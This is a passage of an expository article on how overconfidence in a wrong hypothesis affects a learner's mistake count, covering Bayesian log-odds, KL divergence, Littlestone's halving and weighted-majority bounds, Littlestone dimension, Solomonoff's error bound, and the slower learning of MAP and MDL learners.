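# How extreme confidence in one wrong hypothesis can lead to an unlimited number of mistakes

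## Credence, evidence and the number of mistakes before a change of mind

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is anything, such as a person, a program or a written rule, that makes predictions or takes actions and revises them based on what happens. Learners start with opinions, and if the opinion a learner holds most strongly is false, it will keep acting on that opinion for a while and make errors because it was too sure. Two fields study how many errors this can cause. Bayesian statistics is the theory of how degrees of belief should change with evidence. Online learning theory, a branch of computer science, counts the errors of learners that must predict while they are still learning.

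In the simplest setting, a learner considers two hypotheses, one false and one true, and sees every outcome. The number of mistakes it makes before changing its mind then grows with the logarithm of its overconfidence. A learner whose doubt about the false hypothesis is one part in a trillion makes only about twice as many mistakes as one whose doubt is one part in a million. The number is infinite only if the learner is completely certain, so a less than certain learner can make unlimited mistakes only if some further condition holds.

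### Rounds, mistakes and costs

Online learning theory treats learning as a game in rounds. In each round the learner receives a case, predicts the answer, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes these steps and credits them to Littlestone, the computer scientist who introduced the model in the late 1980s. There is no separate training period. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (2010) explains that mistakes count from the first case onward and that the total is for the worst possible order of cases.

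A mistake bound is a guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes a learner makes, however long it runs. Suppose one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly right, which is called the "realizable" case. If d, a measure of how rich the set of hypotheses is, is finite, then a good learner makes at most d mistakes. *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (2026) restates this result of Littlestone's as its starting point.

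A mistake is a round in which the learner makes a wrong prediction or takes an inferior action, however large or small the resulting loss. For example, an operator might decide each day whether to trust a pump or pay for a backup. If a backup costs 1 unit and a failure without one costs 20, trusting the pump is the inferior action whenever the chance of failure is above 5%, even on days when the pump works. The operator can therefore make many mistakes but have only a few accidents.

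Some learners predict a probability instead of a yes or no. Their loss is usually the distance between that probability and the outcome, as in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023). A learner that gives 30% to an event that then happens loses 0.7, which is also the chance it would have been wrong if it had randomly answered yes with probability 30% and no otherwise.

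An abstention is a round on which the learner declines to commit. The basic protocol doesn't allow abstentions, but they are often possible in practice. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, describes an inspector of factory goods who has three choices after each item: accept the batch, reject it, or make another test. Testing again is not a mistake, though it takes time and money. Jaynes insists that probability theory alone cannot determine when the inspector should stop testing and decide, because that depends on what each kind of error costs.

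### Belief as a running total

A learner's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it gives to that hypothesis being true. The prior weight, w, is its credence in the true hypothesis before it sees any data. If there are only two hypotheses and the learner is 99.9999% sure of the wrong one, w is one in a million.

Bayes' rule determines how credence should change, and it is most convenient to use with odds, the ratio of two credences. Alan Turing used this form in wartime codebreaking and called it the factor principle: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition) illustrates the principle with causes of death. It assumes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of these men die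 in bed, compared with one in four men who die of other causes. (Turing adds that these facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) The odds on heart failure start at 1 to 4. A death in bed is 8/3 times as likely if the cause was heart failure, so learning that a man died in bed raises the odds to 2 to 3, a credence of 40%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Write W for the wrong hypothesis, T for the true one, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the outcomes, which are independent of one another under either hypothesis. After any number of trials,

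$$\ln\frac{P(W\mid \text{data})}{P(T\mid \text{data})}=\ln\frac{P(W)}{P(T)}-\sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid T)}{P(x_i\mid W)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the wrong hypothesis. Each term in the sum is the evidence that one outcome gives for the true hypothesis, and it is negative when the outcome favors the wrong one. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, stated the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Turing preferred base 10 and used the deciban, which is about 0.23 nats. Good describes the deciban in *Weight of Evidence* as roughly the smallest amount of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

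Log-odds make extreme credences easy to compare. Credences of 0.999999 and 1 − 10⁻¹² differ by less than one part in a million, and few people have an intuition for the gap, but their log-odds are 13.8 and 27.6 nats, or 60 and 120 decibans.

### How long the wrong hypothesis lasts

If log-odds are a stock that evidence runs down, the time to exhaust it depends on the average rate of loss. That rate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true hypothesis to the wrong one, the average of the evidence per observation when the truth is generating the data:

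$$D=\sum_x P(x\mid T)\,\ln\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid W)}.$$

D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two hypotheses make identical predictions. The number of observations before the learner reaches even odds is about the initial log-odds of the wrong hypothesis divided by D. A lemma of Abraham Wald, the founder of sequential testing, justifies this estimate. The lemma, as presented in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, is that the average number of observations times the average evidence in each equals the average total evidence when the observations stop.

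Now let the operator believe that the pump fails on 1% of days, when in fact it fails on 10%. A failure is ten times as likely under the truth, so each one carries ln 10, or 2.30 nats, against the wrong hypothesis. A day without failure is slightly more likely under the wrong hypothesis, and hands back 0.095 nats. The average is

$$D = 0.1\times 2.303 - 0.9\times 0.0953 \approx 0.1445 \text{ nats per day}.$$

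An operator who starts with a credence of 0.999999 needs about 13.8 / 0.1445 ≈ 96 days to reach even odds and sees about 10 failures in that time. Starting at 1 − 10⁻¹², it takes 191 days and 19 failures. Six failures in a row would bring the first operator to even odds, but it usually takes more because days without a failure restore some of the old belief, and about 24 of them cancel one failure.

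These averages are rough. The failure that reverses the balance of odds usually pushes them past even, by up to 2.3 nats, so the true average for the first operator is somewhere between 96 and 112 days. Individual runs vary far more, with a standard deviation close to 50 days. Good reports a theorem of Turing's that implies similarly wide variation for evidence with a bell-shaped distribution. If the average is 16 decibans, enough to multiply the odds by 40, one experiment in six yields less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5.

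Another of Turing's results explains why the logarithm of the odds is the right quantity to track. The average factor in favor of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. In the pump example, a failure happens a tenth of the time and multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 0.1. An uneventful day happens nine times out of ten and multiplies them by 1.1. The average is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so the odds do not fall on average. A few lucky runs in which they climb very high balance the many in which they collapse. Their logarithm, however, falls steadily. Russo's *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) uses the same calculation to show that the odds of a wrong hypothesis typically decay exponentially, at a rate equal to the divergence.

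The operator's costs have only a small effect on when the switch happens. If an unprotected failure costs 20 units, an operator who weighs both hypotheses by credence starts paying for the backup after about 94 days, when the odds on the wrong hypothesis have fallen to 5 to 4. If a failure costs 50 units, the operator switches after about 81 days, when the odds are still 8 to 1. The operator then makes fewer mistakes but loses more in total, because each day of misplaced trust wastes 4 units on average instead of 1.

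A rule could abandon the false belief sooner only by giving up some protection against abandoning a true one. The operator's stubbornness provides that protection. If the pump really did fail just 1% of the time, the chance that bad luck would ever bring the odds down to even would be at most about one in a million. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that, for independent observations, any rule that has a false-alarm probability of at most α and is certain to detect the truth eventually needs on average at least ln(1/α) / D observations. For α of one in a million, that is the same 96 days. Wald's one-sided test, which stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, attains this limit as α shrinks.

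At a credence of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite, and subtracting any finite amount of evidence leaves them infinite. The operator would watch the pump fail every tenth day forever without changing their mind. Statisticians guard against this with Cromwell's rule, which forbids a credence of 0 or 1 in any empirical hypothesis. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, calls such an assignment an act of faith, not of reasoning. A program can also make this assignment by accident. If it stores credences as double-precision numbers, it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ up to 1, and no later evidence can change the credence. Storing the log-odds instead avoids the problem.

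### Sure of the hypothesis, or sure of the next outcome

Someone who says "I am certain the pump won't fail" may have very high credence in a hypothesis that allows for occasional failures, or may hold, perhaps with much lower credence, a hypothesis under which failure is impossible. Credence in the hypothesis determines the log-odds that evidence must overcome before the person changes their mind, while the confidence of the hypothesis's own predictions determines how much a single surprise reduces those log-odds.

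In the table, the true failure rate is always 10%, and the failure rate under the wrong hypothesis varies. The first three rows use the basic estimate, and the last row uses the average wait for one failure.

| Failure rate under the wrong hypothesis | Average evidence per day (nats) | Days and failures to even odds, credence 0.999999 | Days and failures to even odds, credence 1 − 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
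| 9% | 0.0006 | 23,400 and 2,340 | 46,700 and 4,670 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 669 and 67 | 1,338 and 134 |
| 1% | 0.1445 | 96 and 10 | 191 and 19 |
| 0% | infinite | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

A million-fold increase in overconfidence at most doubles the count across a row, while the count changes by a factor of thousands down a column. In the last row, credence makes no difference. An outcome with probability zero under the hypothesis multiplies its odds by zero, so one failure eliminates the hypothesis however strongly the operator believed it. The exception is again a credence of exactly 1. The operator has then given the failure itself a probability of zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, which yields no new credence. If the hypothesis instead gives failure a probability of one in a million, two failures usually overturn it from a credence of 0.999999, and three from 1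 − 10⁻¹².

Suppose one operator has credence 0.999999 in "never fails" and another has the same credence in "fails 1% of the time". The first gives a failure tomorrow a probability of one in ten million, and the second gives it about one in a hundred. The first operator's forecast is far more overconfident, yet that operator recovers from the error about ten times faster, so how extreme a forecast is tells us little about how long the error will last.

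Scientific laws are in the last row. Costa takes the old problem of whether the sun will always rise and compares the law that it always does with the alternative that it rises with some unknown frequency. After n sunrises in a row, the evidence multiplies the odds on the law by n + 1. A single failure to rise multiplies them by 0, which wipes out all the accumulated support. On this view, falsification is the extreme case of ordinary updating.

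Confident predictions also help an unlikely hypothesis gain credence if it is true. Jaynes imagines an inspector who thinks that either one-sixth or one-third of the widgets in a box are defective, and who gives a prior of one in a million to a third hypothesis, that the machine making them has broken and 99% are defective. Eleven defective widgets in a row make the third hypothesis more likely than not. But one good widget lowers the evidence for it, relative to the one-sixth hypothesis, by about 19 decibans, which is more than two further defective widgets would raise it.

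When two hypotheses are close, the count in the table grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between them, which is far steeper than its logarithmic dependence on credence. This often does little harm, because close hypotheses usually recommend nearly the same actions. If a backup costs 1 unit and a failure costs 20, an operator who believes the failure rate is 9% buys the backup anyway and makes no mistake. But if the break-even point falls between the believed rate and the true one, say at 9.5%, each day of misplaced trust wastes about a twentieth of the price of a backup. Over 23,400 such days, the operator wastes the price of more than 1,200 backups, against fewer than 100 for the operator who believed the rate was 1%.

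Even so, all these numbers are finite. Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the textbook lesson that enough data overwhelms any prior that is not pathological. For overconfidence alone to keep the pump operator wrong for a million days, the prior weight on the truth would have to be about one in 10 to the power 62,700. The count is already unlimited in the sense that, for any number of mistakes, some credence is extreme enough to produce it. But each learner with some doubt, however slight, can expect to stop making mistakes after a finite number. The same logarithm limits the mistakes of learners that take a weighted vote over many hypotheses.

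If the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of overconfidence, something else must be true for a learner to go on making mistakes forever, or for the count to grow far faster than the logarithm. The learner may act on its single favorite among a great many hypotheses, give the truth a prior weight of zero, live in a changing world, behave in ways that hide its errors, have no option to say "I don't know", or be able to make a mistake it can't recover from.

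## Weighted votes over many hypotheses: mistakes grow with the logarithm of the prior

The pump operator had only two hypotheses to weigh, but most learners have thousands or millions, nearly all of which may be wrong. A mixture learner, which predicts by a credence-weighted vote or average of all its hypotheses, need not make a separate mistake for each wrong one, because a single mistake counts against every hypothesis that voted for it.

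### The halving argument

Suppose each hypothesis gives a definite yes or no in every case, and one of them is always right. The learner gives the hypotheses weights that sum to 1, with weight w on the true one. In each round it predicts the answer with more total weight, then sees the right answer and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, calls the version with equal weights the halving algorithm and traces forms of the idea back to a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald.

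When the learner makes a mistake, the hypotheses behind its prediction held at least half of the remaining weight, and it now discards them all. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the original weight is left. The true hypothesis is never wrong, so the learner never discards it, and the remaining weight can't fall below w. Therefore

$$w\le 2^{-m},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\le\log_2\frac1w .$$

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, w is 1/1,024 and the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. With a million, log₂(1/w) is 19.93, so the learner makes at most 19.

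Overconfidence in a single false hypothesis causes even fewer mistakes here than the bound allows. Suppose a learner puts a credence of 0.999999 on one false hypothesis and divides the remaining millionth equally among 1,000 others, one of them true. The bound is 29 mistakes, but the learner can make at most 10, because its first mistake eliminates the favorite and the 1,000 equal hypotheses can cause only nine more. Any credence above one half has the same effect, because the favorite then decides every vote until it is eliminated. For overconfidence to cause as many mistakes as the bound allows, it has to come in layers, with half the weight on one false hypothesis, a quarter on the next, and so on, so that when a mistake eliminates one false favorite, another decides the next vote. Twenty hypotheses weighted this way can cause 19 mistakes (if ties go to the favorite), as many as a million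 equally weighted ones.

A designer can also use a prior to allocate mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, show that the designer can choose a separate limit Mᵢ on the mistakes the learner will make if hypothesis i is true, as long as the sum of 2 to the power −Mᵢ over all the hypotheses is less than 2. A limit of 19 for each of a million hypotheses gives a sum of 1.91. A limit of zero for one favorite and 20 for each of the others gives 1.95. The designer can therefore guarantee that the learner makes no mistakes if the favorite is true by allowing one more mistake if any other hypothesis is true.

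These limits hold even if an adversary picks the cases, so nobody can predict when the mistakes will come, as Littlestone points out. An easy case might repeat for years before a new one exposes the error.

### The Littlestone dimension

The logarithm of the number of hypotheses is often too pessimistic. Suppose exactly one of 2²⁰ switches (about a million) is faulty, and in each round the learner must say whether a particular switch is the faulty one. The majority answer is always no. Only the faulty switch can prove it wrong, and that one mistake identifies the switch, so the learner makes at most one mistake where the logarithm allows 20. (A learner that must never be wrong, and abstains whenever it is unsure, may need 2²⁰ − 1 abstentions on the same problem, as Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*.)

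If the unknown is instead a number from 1 to 1,024, and each question is whether it is greater than some value, an adversary can force many more mistakes. It asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever that answer was. Half the range is still possible after each question, so the adversary can do this ten times.

The Littlestone dimension measures this difference. It is defined using a tree of questions, each with a yes branch and a no branch, with d questions on every path from top to bottom. A set of hypotheses shatters the tree if, for every path, some hypothesis in the set gives the answers along it. The set's dimension is the largest d for which it shatters such a tree. Littlestone called this the optimal mistake bound, and Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz renamed it after him in *Agnostic Online Learning*.

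No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes, because an adversary can walk down the tree, contradict the learner at every question, and still have a hypothesis that fits all the answers. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm guarantees at most d. For each case, it splits the surviving hypotheses into those that answer yes and those that answer no, and gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the full surviving set, because joining their trees under the current question would make a deeper tree than that dimension allows. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving set by at least one, and since the dimension starts at d, the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

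The optimal algorithm needs no prior, because it compares how hard the two groups of hypotheses would be to learn and ignores their credence. Littlestone constructs an example with nine hypotheses, where five predict no on one case and four predict yes. Finding the right hypothesis among the five takes at most one more mistake, but among the four it can take two. A majority vote predicts no and can make three mistakes in all. The optimal algorithm predicts yes and never makes more than two. Ben-David and colleagues show that randomizing the answers can at best halve the expected number of mistakes.

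The dimension can also be finite when there are infinitely many hypotheses. For an endless row of switches it is still 1, even though equal weights are impossible. If the unknown is a threshold that could be any whole number, the dimension is infinite, and no single limit on mistakes holds for every possible truth. A prior can still give each truth its own limit. If the i-th hypothesis has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), a weighting that Littlestone and Warmuth use, the learner makes at most 39 mistakes when the millionth hypothesis is true. The number of mistakes is finite whichever hypothesis is true, but it has no upper bound across all of them, just as with ever more extreme credences in the pump example.

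### Experts who are all sometimes wrong

If no hypothesis is perfect, the halving algorithm eventually discards them all and cannot vote. The weighted majority algorithm fixes this by reducing the weights of hypotheses instead of removing them. It treats the hypotheses as a pool of experts, each of which may be a fixed rule or another learning program. The learner follows the weighted vote, and whenever the vote is wrong, it multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a penalty factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

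The proof is much the same as before. At each mistake, the experts who were wrong hold at least half the total weight, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. An expert that starts with a share wᵢ of the weight and makes mᵢ mistakes keeps at least wᵢ times β to the power mᵢ. Comparing the two gives a limit on the learner's mistakes, m, for every expert i:

$$m\le\frac{\ln(1/w_i)+m_i\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}} .$$

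The first term is a fixed number of mistakes due to giving a good expert too little weight at the start, and it again grows logarithmically as that weight shrinks. The second term is a multiple of that expert's own mistakes. Changing the penalty factor lowers one term and raises the other, as the table shows for a best expert that starts with one millionth of the weight.

| Penalty factor β | Fixed cost, in mistakes | Mistakes allowed per mistake of the best expert | Limit if the best expert makes 1,000 mistakes |
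|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 3.85 | 3,874 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 2.41 | 2,457 |
| 0.9 | 269 | 2.05 | 2,323 |
| 0.99 | 2,756 | 2.01 | 4,761 |

A starting share of one in a trillion would double the fixed cost and leave the third column unchanged.

The penalty is closely related to Bayes' rule. If every hypothesis has the form "this expert is wrong at random with probability ε", then a wrong answer multiplies the expert's odds relative to one who was right by ε/(1 − ε). A penalty factor β of 0.5 corresponds to experts who are wrong a third of the time, and a factor of 1/9 to experts who are wrong 10% of the time. Each mistake is ln(1/β) nats of evidence against the expert, so a learner that expects its experts to be unreliable takes longer to drop a bad one, like the pump operator who believed in a 5% failure rate.

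No penalty factor brings the third column below 2, and Littlestone and Warmuth prove that no deterministic learner can do better. An adversary picks a case on which two experts disagree, presents it 2k + 1 times, and contradicts the learner every time. One of the two experts is right in most rounds, so it makes at most k mistakes while the learner makes 2k + 1. A learner can avoid this limit by choosing an expert at random in each round, with probabilities equal to the weights. The multiple then approaches 1 as β approaches 1, provided the answers don't depend on the random choice.

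If even the best hypothesis keeps making mistakes, the learner will too, so no finite limit on the total is possible. Theorists then bound the regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. For N hypotheses and T rounds, Ben-David and colleagues give a randomized learner with an expected regret of at most √(½ T ln N). With a million hypotheses and a million rounds, the bound is about 2,600 extra mistakes, or roughly one in every 380 rounds.

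They also treat a case in which one hypothesis is true but the feedback is unreliable. Suppose each answer the learner receives has a 25% chance of being false, independently of the others. A learner with a million hypotheses can keep its expected number of mistakes, measured against the true answers, to about 103 however long it runs, so it eventually stops making mistakes even though about a quarter of its feedback is still false.

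### Solomonoff's bound for random sequences

Many sequences are random, so even someone who knew the exact probabilities would sometimes guess wrong. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture learner for such sequences that includes every probability distribution a computer can calculate. A distribution μ has prior weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of K(μ) halves the weight. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

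Solomonoff published a bound on this learner's errors in 1978. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates it for sequences of zeros and ones. Let μₖ be the true probability that the k-th digit is 1, given the digits before it, and let ξₖ be the probability the mixture assigns. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\big[(\xi_k-\mu_k)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac12\ln\frac1w\;=\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

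where **E** is the average over the sequences that the true distribution generates and w is the prior weight of that distribution. (For Solomonoff's prior, the equality ignores a constant that depends on the programming language.)

The proof starts with the mixture, which contains w times the true distribution and so gives any sequence at least w times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term for each digit, and the average of each term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for that round, the same quantity that determined how fast the pump operator learned. The expected total divergence over all rounds is therefore also at most ln(1/w). In each round the squared gap between the two probabilities is at most half the divergence, so the expected total of the squared gaps is at most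 half of ln(1/w).

If w is one in a million, the squared gaps add up to at most 6.9 on average. The mixture's forecast can therefore be off by more than 0.1 in at most about 690 rounds on average, out of infinitely many. If w is one in a trillion, the limit is about 1,380 rounds. The argument works for any mixture that gives the truth some weight, including one with only a few hypotheses.

Hutter points out that the bound doesn't directly limit wrong guesses. Suppose that an informed predictor, one that knows μ, errs on the n-th digit with probability about 1/n², and the mixture with probability about 1/n. The squared gaps would have a finite sum, and so would the informed predictor's expected errors, but the mixture's expected errors would be infinite. Hutter rules this out. Let E(μ) be the expected number of errors made by an informed predictor that always guesses the more probable digit,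 E(ξ) the number for a learner that does the same with the mixture's probabilities, and H the total divergence between the two distributions, which is at most ln(1/w). Then

$$E(\xi)-E(\mu)\;<\;H+\sqrt{4\,E(\mu)\,H+H^2}.$$

If the informed predictor makes no errors, the learner makes fewer than 2 ln(1/w), or about 28 when the prior weight w is one in a million. If the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the learner makes at most about 249 more at that prior weight, and at most about 361 more at a prior weight of one in a trillion. The limit on extra errors grows only with the square root of the informed predictor's errors, so the two error rates converge.

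The same paper gives a betting game as an example. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colors reversed, and chooses between them in each round by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. The player stakes $3 on a color and receives $5 for a correct guess. Someone who knew the rule would always bet on the chosen die's more common color, be wrong a third of the time, and gain 33 cents a round on average. If they instead bet at random in proportion to the probabilities, they would be wrong four times in nine and lose 22 cents a round on average. Hutter's bound guarantees that a learner using the mixture will be in profit, on average, after about 330 × ln(1/w) rounds, where w is the prior weight of the dealer's rule. If w is one in a million, that is about 4,600 rounds.

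Hutter notes that the true figure may be lower, and Solomonoff's bound shows that it is. The learner bets on the wrong color only if its probability is off by at least 1/6, which can happen in at most about 249 rounds on average. Each such bet loses $1.67 in expectation, so the player is ahead by about round 1,240. These bets are mistakes in the sense of inferior actions, and their number stays finite even though some of the learner's guesses about the dice will be wrong forever.

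### How many mistakes are still to come

A limit on a learner's total errors is little help in predicting how it will do from now on if you have already watched it for a year. Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, and Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, studied this question for Solomonoff's mixture.

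Their example is a sequence in which every observation is the same 512 by 512 picture in 24-bit color. If the picture is as random as possible, the shortest program for the sequence has to contain all of it, which takes 3 × 2²¹ bits, or about 6.3 million. Solomonoff's bound therefore allows millions of errors, yet any sensible predictor will expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times.

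The two papers replace K(μ) with the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it has the data so far, x, as an input. Write this as K(μ | x), and let l be the number of observations already made. The expected total of the future squared gaps is then at most

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2,$$

plus a constant. After the first picture, the program needs only the instruction to repeat its input, so K(μ | x) is close to zero, l is 1, and the limit falls from millions to a constant. The prior weight of the true hypothesis was about 2 to the power −6.3 million, which is a far more extreme doubt than any in the pump example, and one observation removes it because that observation carries 6.3 million bits of evidence.

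For mixtures in general, Chernov and colleagues give a simpler bound. The expected future divergence is at most ln(1/w(x)), where w(x) is the learner's present credence in the truth, regardless of its earlier credence. A learner that started with a credence of one in a million and has since reached one half has at most 0.69 nats of expected divergence ahead of it, down from 13.8 at the start.

The present credence can also be lower than the original one. The total is small only on average over the data the truth is likely to produce, and an unlucky learner may see misleading data. If the pump fails on 10% of days, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of running for 100 days without a failure. An operator who saw that happen would then have 23.3 nats to overcome instead of 13.8. Chernov and colleagues prove that for some untypical sequences of this kind, the expected divergence in the next round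 keeps growing as the sequence gets longer. A second bound in both papers replaces K(l) with a term that depends on how untypical the data so far have been and stays small for most sequences.

### What the theorems assume

These proofs all require the true hypothesis to start with a positive weight. If w is zero, log₂(1/w) is infinite, and a vote among false hypotheses can be wrong forever. The simplest proofs also assume that the truth stays the same, although Littlestone and Warmuth have a variant that recovers when the best expert changes.

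The learner must also find out the right answer in every round. Hearing whether its prediction was correct reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, but not always when there are more possible answers. In the picture example, Chernov and colleagues consider a learner that never sees the picture and only receives a reward when it predicts correctly. In the worst case it has to try every possible picture, so it makes about 2 to the power K(μ) mistakes instead of K(μ). With a million possible answers, such a learner could make 999,999 mistakes. If it receives no feedback, its weights never change.

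A limit on the number of mistakes limits the total damage only if the damage from each mistake is bounded. A learner with a million equally weighted hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes, so if each does at most 50 units of damage, the total is at most 950. If the damage starts at 1 unit and doubles with each mistake, 19 mistakes do 524,287 units of damage, and the total is again proportional to the number of hypotheses. If a single mistake can be fatal, a limit of 19 offers no protection.

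The vote can take a lot of computation, since a learner with a million hypotheses must compute a million predictions every round. Solomonoff's mixture cannot be computed exactly. Many practical learners avoid this work by acting on their most probable hypothesis, but a mistake may then eliminate only that hypothesis instead of half the weight.

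## Acting on the single most probable hypothesis: mistakes grow with the inverse of the prior

A single-hypothesis learner acts on whichever hypothesis currently has the highest credence, so it doesn't need to take a vote among hypotheses. But the limit on its mistakes is about 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, compared with about log₂(1/w) for a learner that votes. If w is one in a million, the voting learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while the single-hypothesis learner can make 999,999.

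### A million rivals that fail one at a time

Suppose a machine prints the digit 1 in every round. A learner gives equal weight to N hypotheses, one true and the others rivals numbered from 1 to N − 1. Rival i predicts a 1 in every round before round i and a 0 from then on, so the machine's output refutes it in round i. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this construction to show how slowly a learner can learn when it acts only on its most probable hypothesis.

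Ties go to the rival with the lowest number. In round 1 the learner acts on rival 1, predicts 0, and is wrong. All the other hypotheses predicted 1, so this mistake eliminates only rival 1. The same happens with rival 2 in round 2, and so on until no rivals are left. If N is 2²⁰, the learner makes 1,048,575 mistakes. A majority vote makes at most 20 mistakes on any problem with this many hypotheses, and on this one it makes at most one, in the round when only the truth and the last rival are left.

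The learner's beliefs are never overconfident here. In round 1 it gives rival 1 a credence of about one in a million, and its credences imply that the next digit is almost certainly a 1. It predicts 0 because its rule uses only the most probable hypothesis, and so it treats a credence of one in a million like certainty.

No set of deterministic hypotheses can cause more mistakes than this. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so a false one can be the most probable only if its prior weight is at least w, the prior weight of the true one. The weights sum to 1, so at most 1/w hypotheses, including the true one, have that much weight. Each mistake eliminates one of the false ones, so there are at most 1/w − 1 mistakes.

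A false deterministic hypothesis causes at most one mistake, however strongly the learner believes it, so a large total requires many false hypotheses that each become the most probable in turn. The earlier learner, with a credence of 0.999999 in one false hypothesis and 1,000 equally weighted alternatives, could make at most 10 mistakes by voting. Its prior weight on the truth is one in a billion, so the general limit for acting on the most probable hypothesis is almost a billion mistakes. But this learner can make at most 1,000, one because of the favorite and 999 because of the other false hypotheses. Lowering its credence in the favorite to 1% would not change this maximum.

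The hypotheses must also fail in roughly the order in which they lead. Suppose the learner breaks ties by a random ranking and starts with rival 500,000. It then predicts correctly for 499,999 rounds, during which the machine refutes all the lower-numbered rivals. The average number of mistakes is about 13, whether the learner uses a random ranking or picks a surviving hypothesis at random in each round. The learner therefore makes a million mistakes only if the order is unlucky or an adversary knows which hypothesis is leading.

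Suppose a learner is looking for one faulty switch among 2²⁰, and an adversary always asks about the switch the learner currently suspects. The answer is no each time until only the faulty switch is left, so the learner makes 1,048,575 mistakes, where a vote makes one. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) point out in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* that with an endless row of switches the adversary can force a mistake in every round, so no single limit holds for every possible faulty switch. A prior still gives each possible faulty switch its own limit. If the i-th switch has weight 1/(i(i + 1)) and the millionth is faulty, the limit is 999,999 mistakes, compared with 39 for a vote.

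Hanneke and colleagues also determine when a learner that must act on one of its own hypotheses can be forced to make many mistakes. Their measure is the dual Helly number, k, which is the smallest number such that every set of answers that fits no hypothesis contains k or fewer answers that together fit none. With 2²⁰ switches, the answer "no" for every switch fits no hypothesis, but removing any one of these answers leaves a set that fits one, so k is 2²⁰. An adversary can force any such learner to make at least k − 1 mistakes. If d is the Littlestone dimension, some such learner makes at most a constant times d × k × log k mistakes.

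The proposed remedy is a majority vote among a few well-chosen hypotheses, which brings the number of mistakes back to within a constant factor of d. The number of hypotheses needed depends only on the set they are chosen from. For the switches, three are enough. With a different faulty switch under each hypothesis, no switch gets more than one yes vote, so the majority vote is always no and is wrong only once, about the switch that is actually faulty.

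### Maximum a posteriori and minimum description length

Statisticians call the hypothesis with the highest credence the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. One form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the same hypothesis by minimizing the total length of a description of the hypothesis and the data together. Describing a hypothesis ν with prior weight w(ν) takes −log₂ w(ν) bits, and describing the data x, to which ν gives probability ν(x), takes another −log₂ ν(x) bits. Minimizing the sum is the same as maximizing w(ν) × ν(x), which is proportional to the credence in ν after seeing the data.

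This way of predicting is common. Poland and Hutter observe that people approximate MDL prediction when they train a neural network with a penalty that prevents overfitting and then predict with that network alone.

They analyze hypotheses that assign probabilities, so the data may never refute a wrong one outright. They measure error by the expected sum, over infinitely many rounds and all possible digits, of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. With this measure, the upper bound for a mixture is ln(1/w). They study two main versions of MDL. The static version finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. The dynamic version finds the best hypothesis for each possible continuation of the data and compares the scores of these hypotheses.

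| Learner | Limit on total squared error | Limit if w = 2⁻²⁰ | Total in the example of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic MDL (scores scaled to sum to 1) | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million | 524,000 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million | 2.1 million, if ties go to the rivals |

Both versions have finite total error, so their forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But the limits on their total error are exponentially larger than the mixture's, and the last column shows that the errors themselves also differ. The dynamic version gives each digit a probability of one half for N − 1 rounds because, in round t, the best hypothesis for data that end in 0 is rival t, the best for data that end in 1 is any other survivor, and all of these hypotheses have the same weight.

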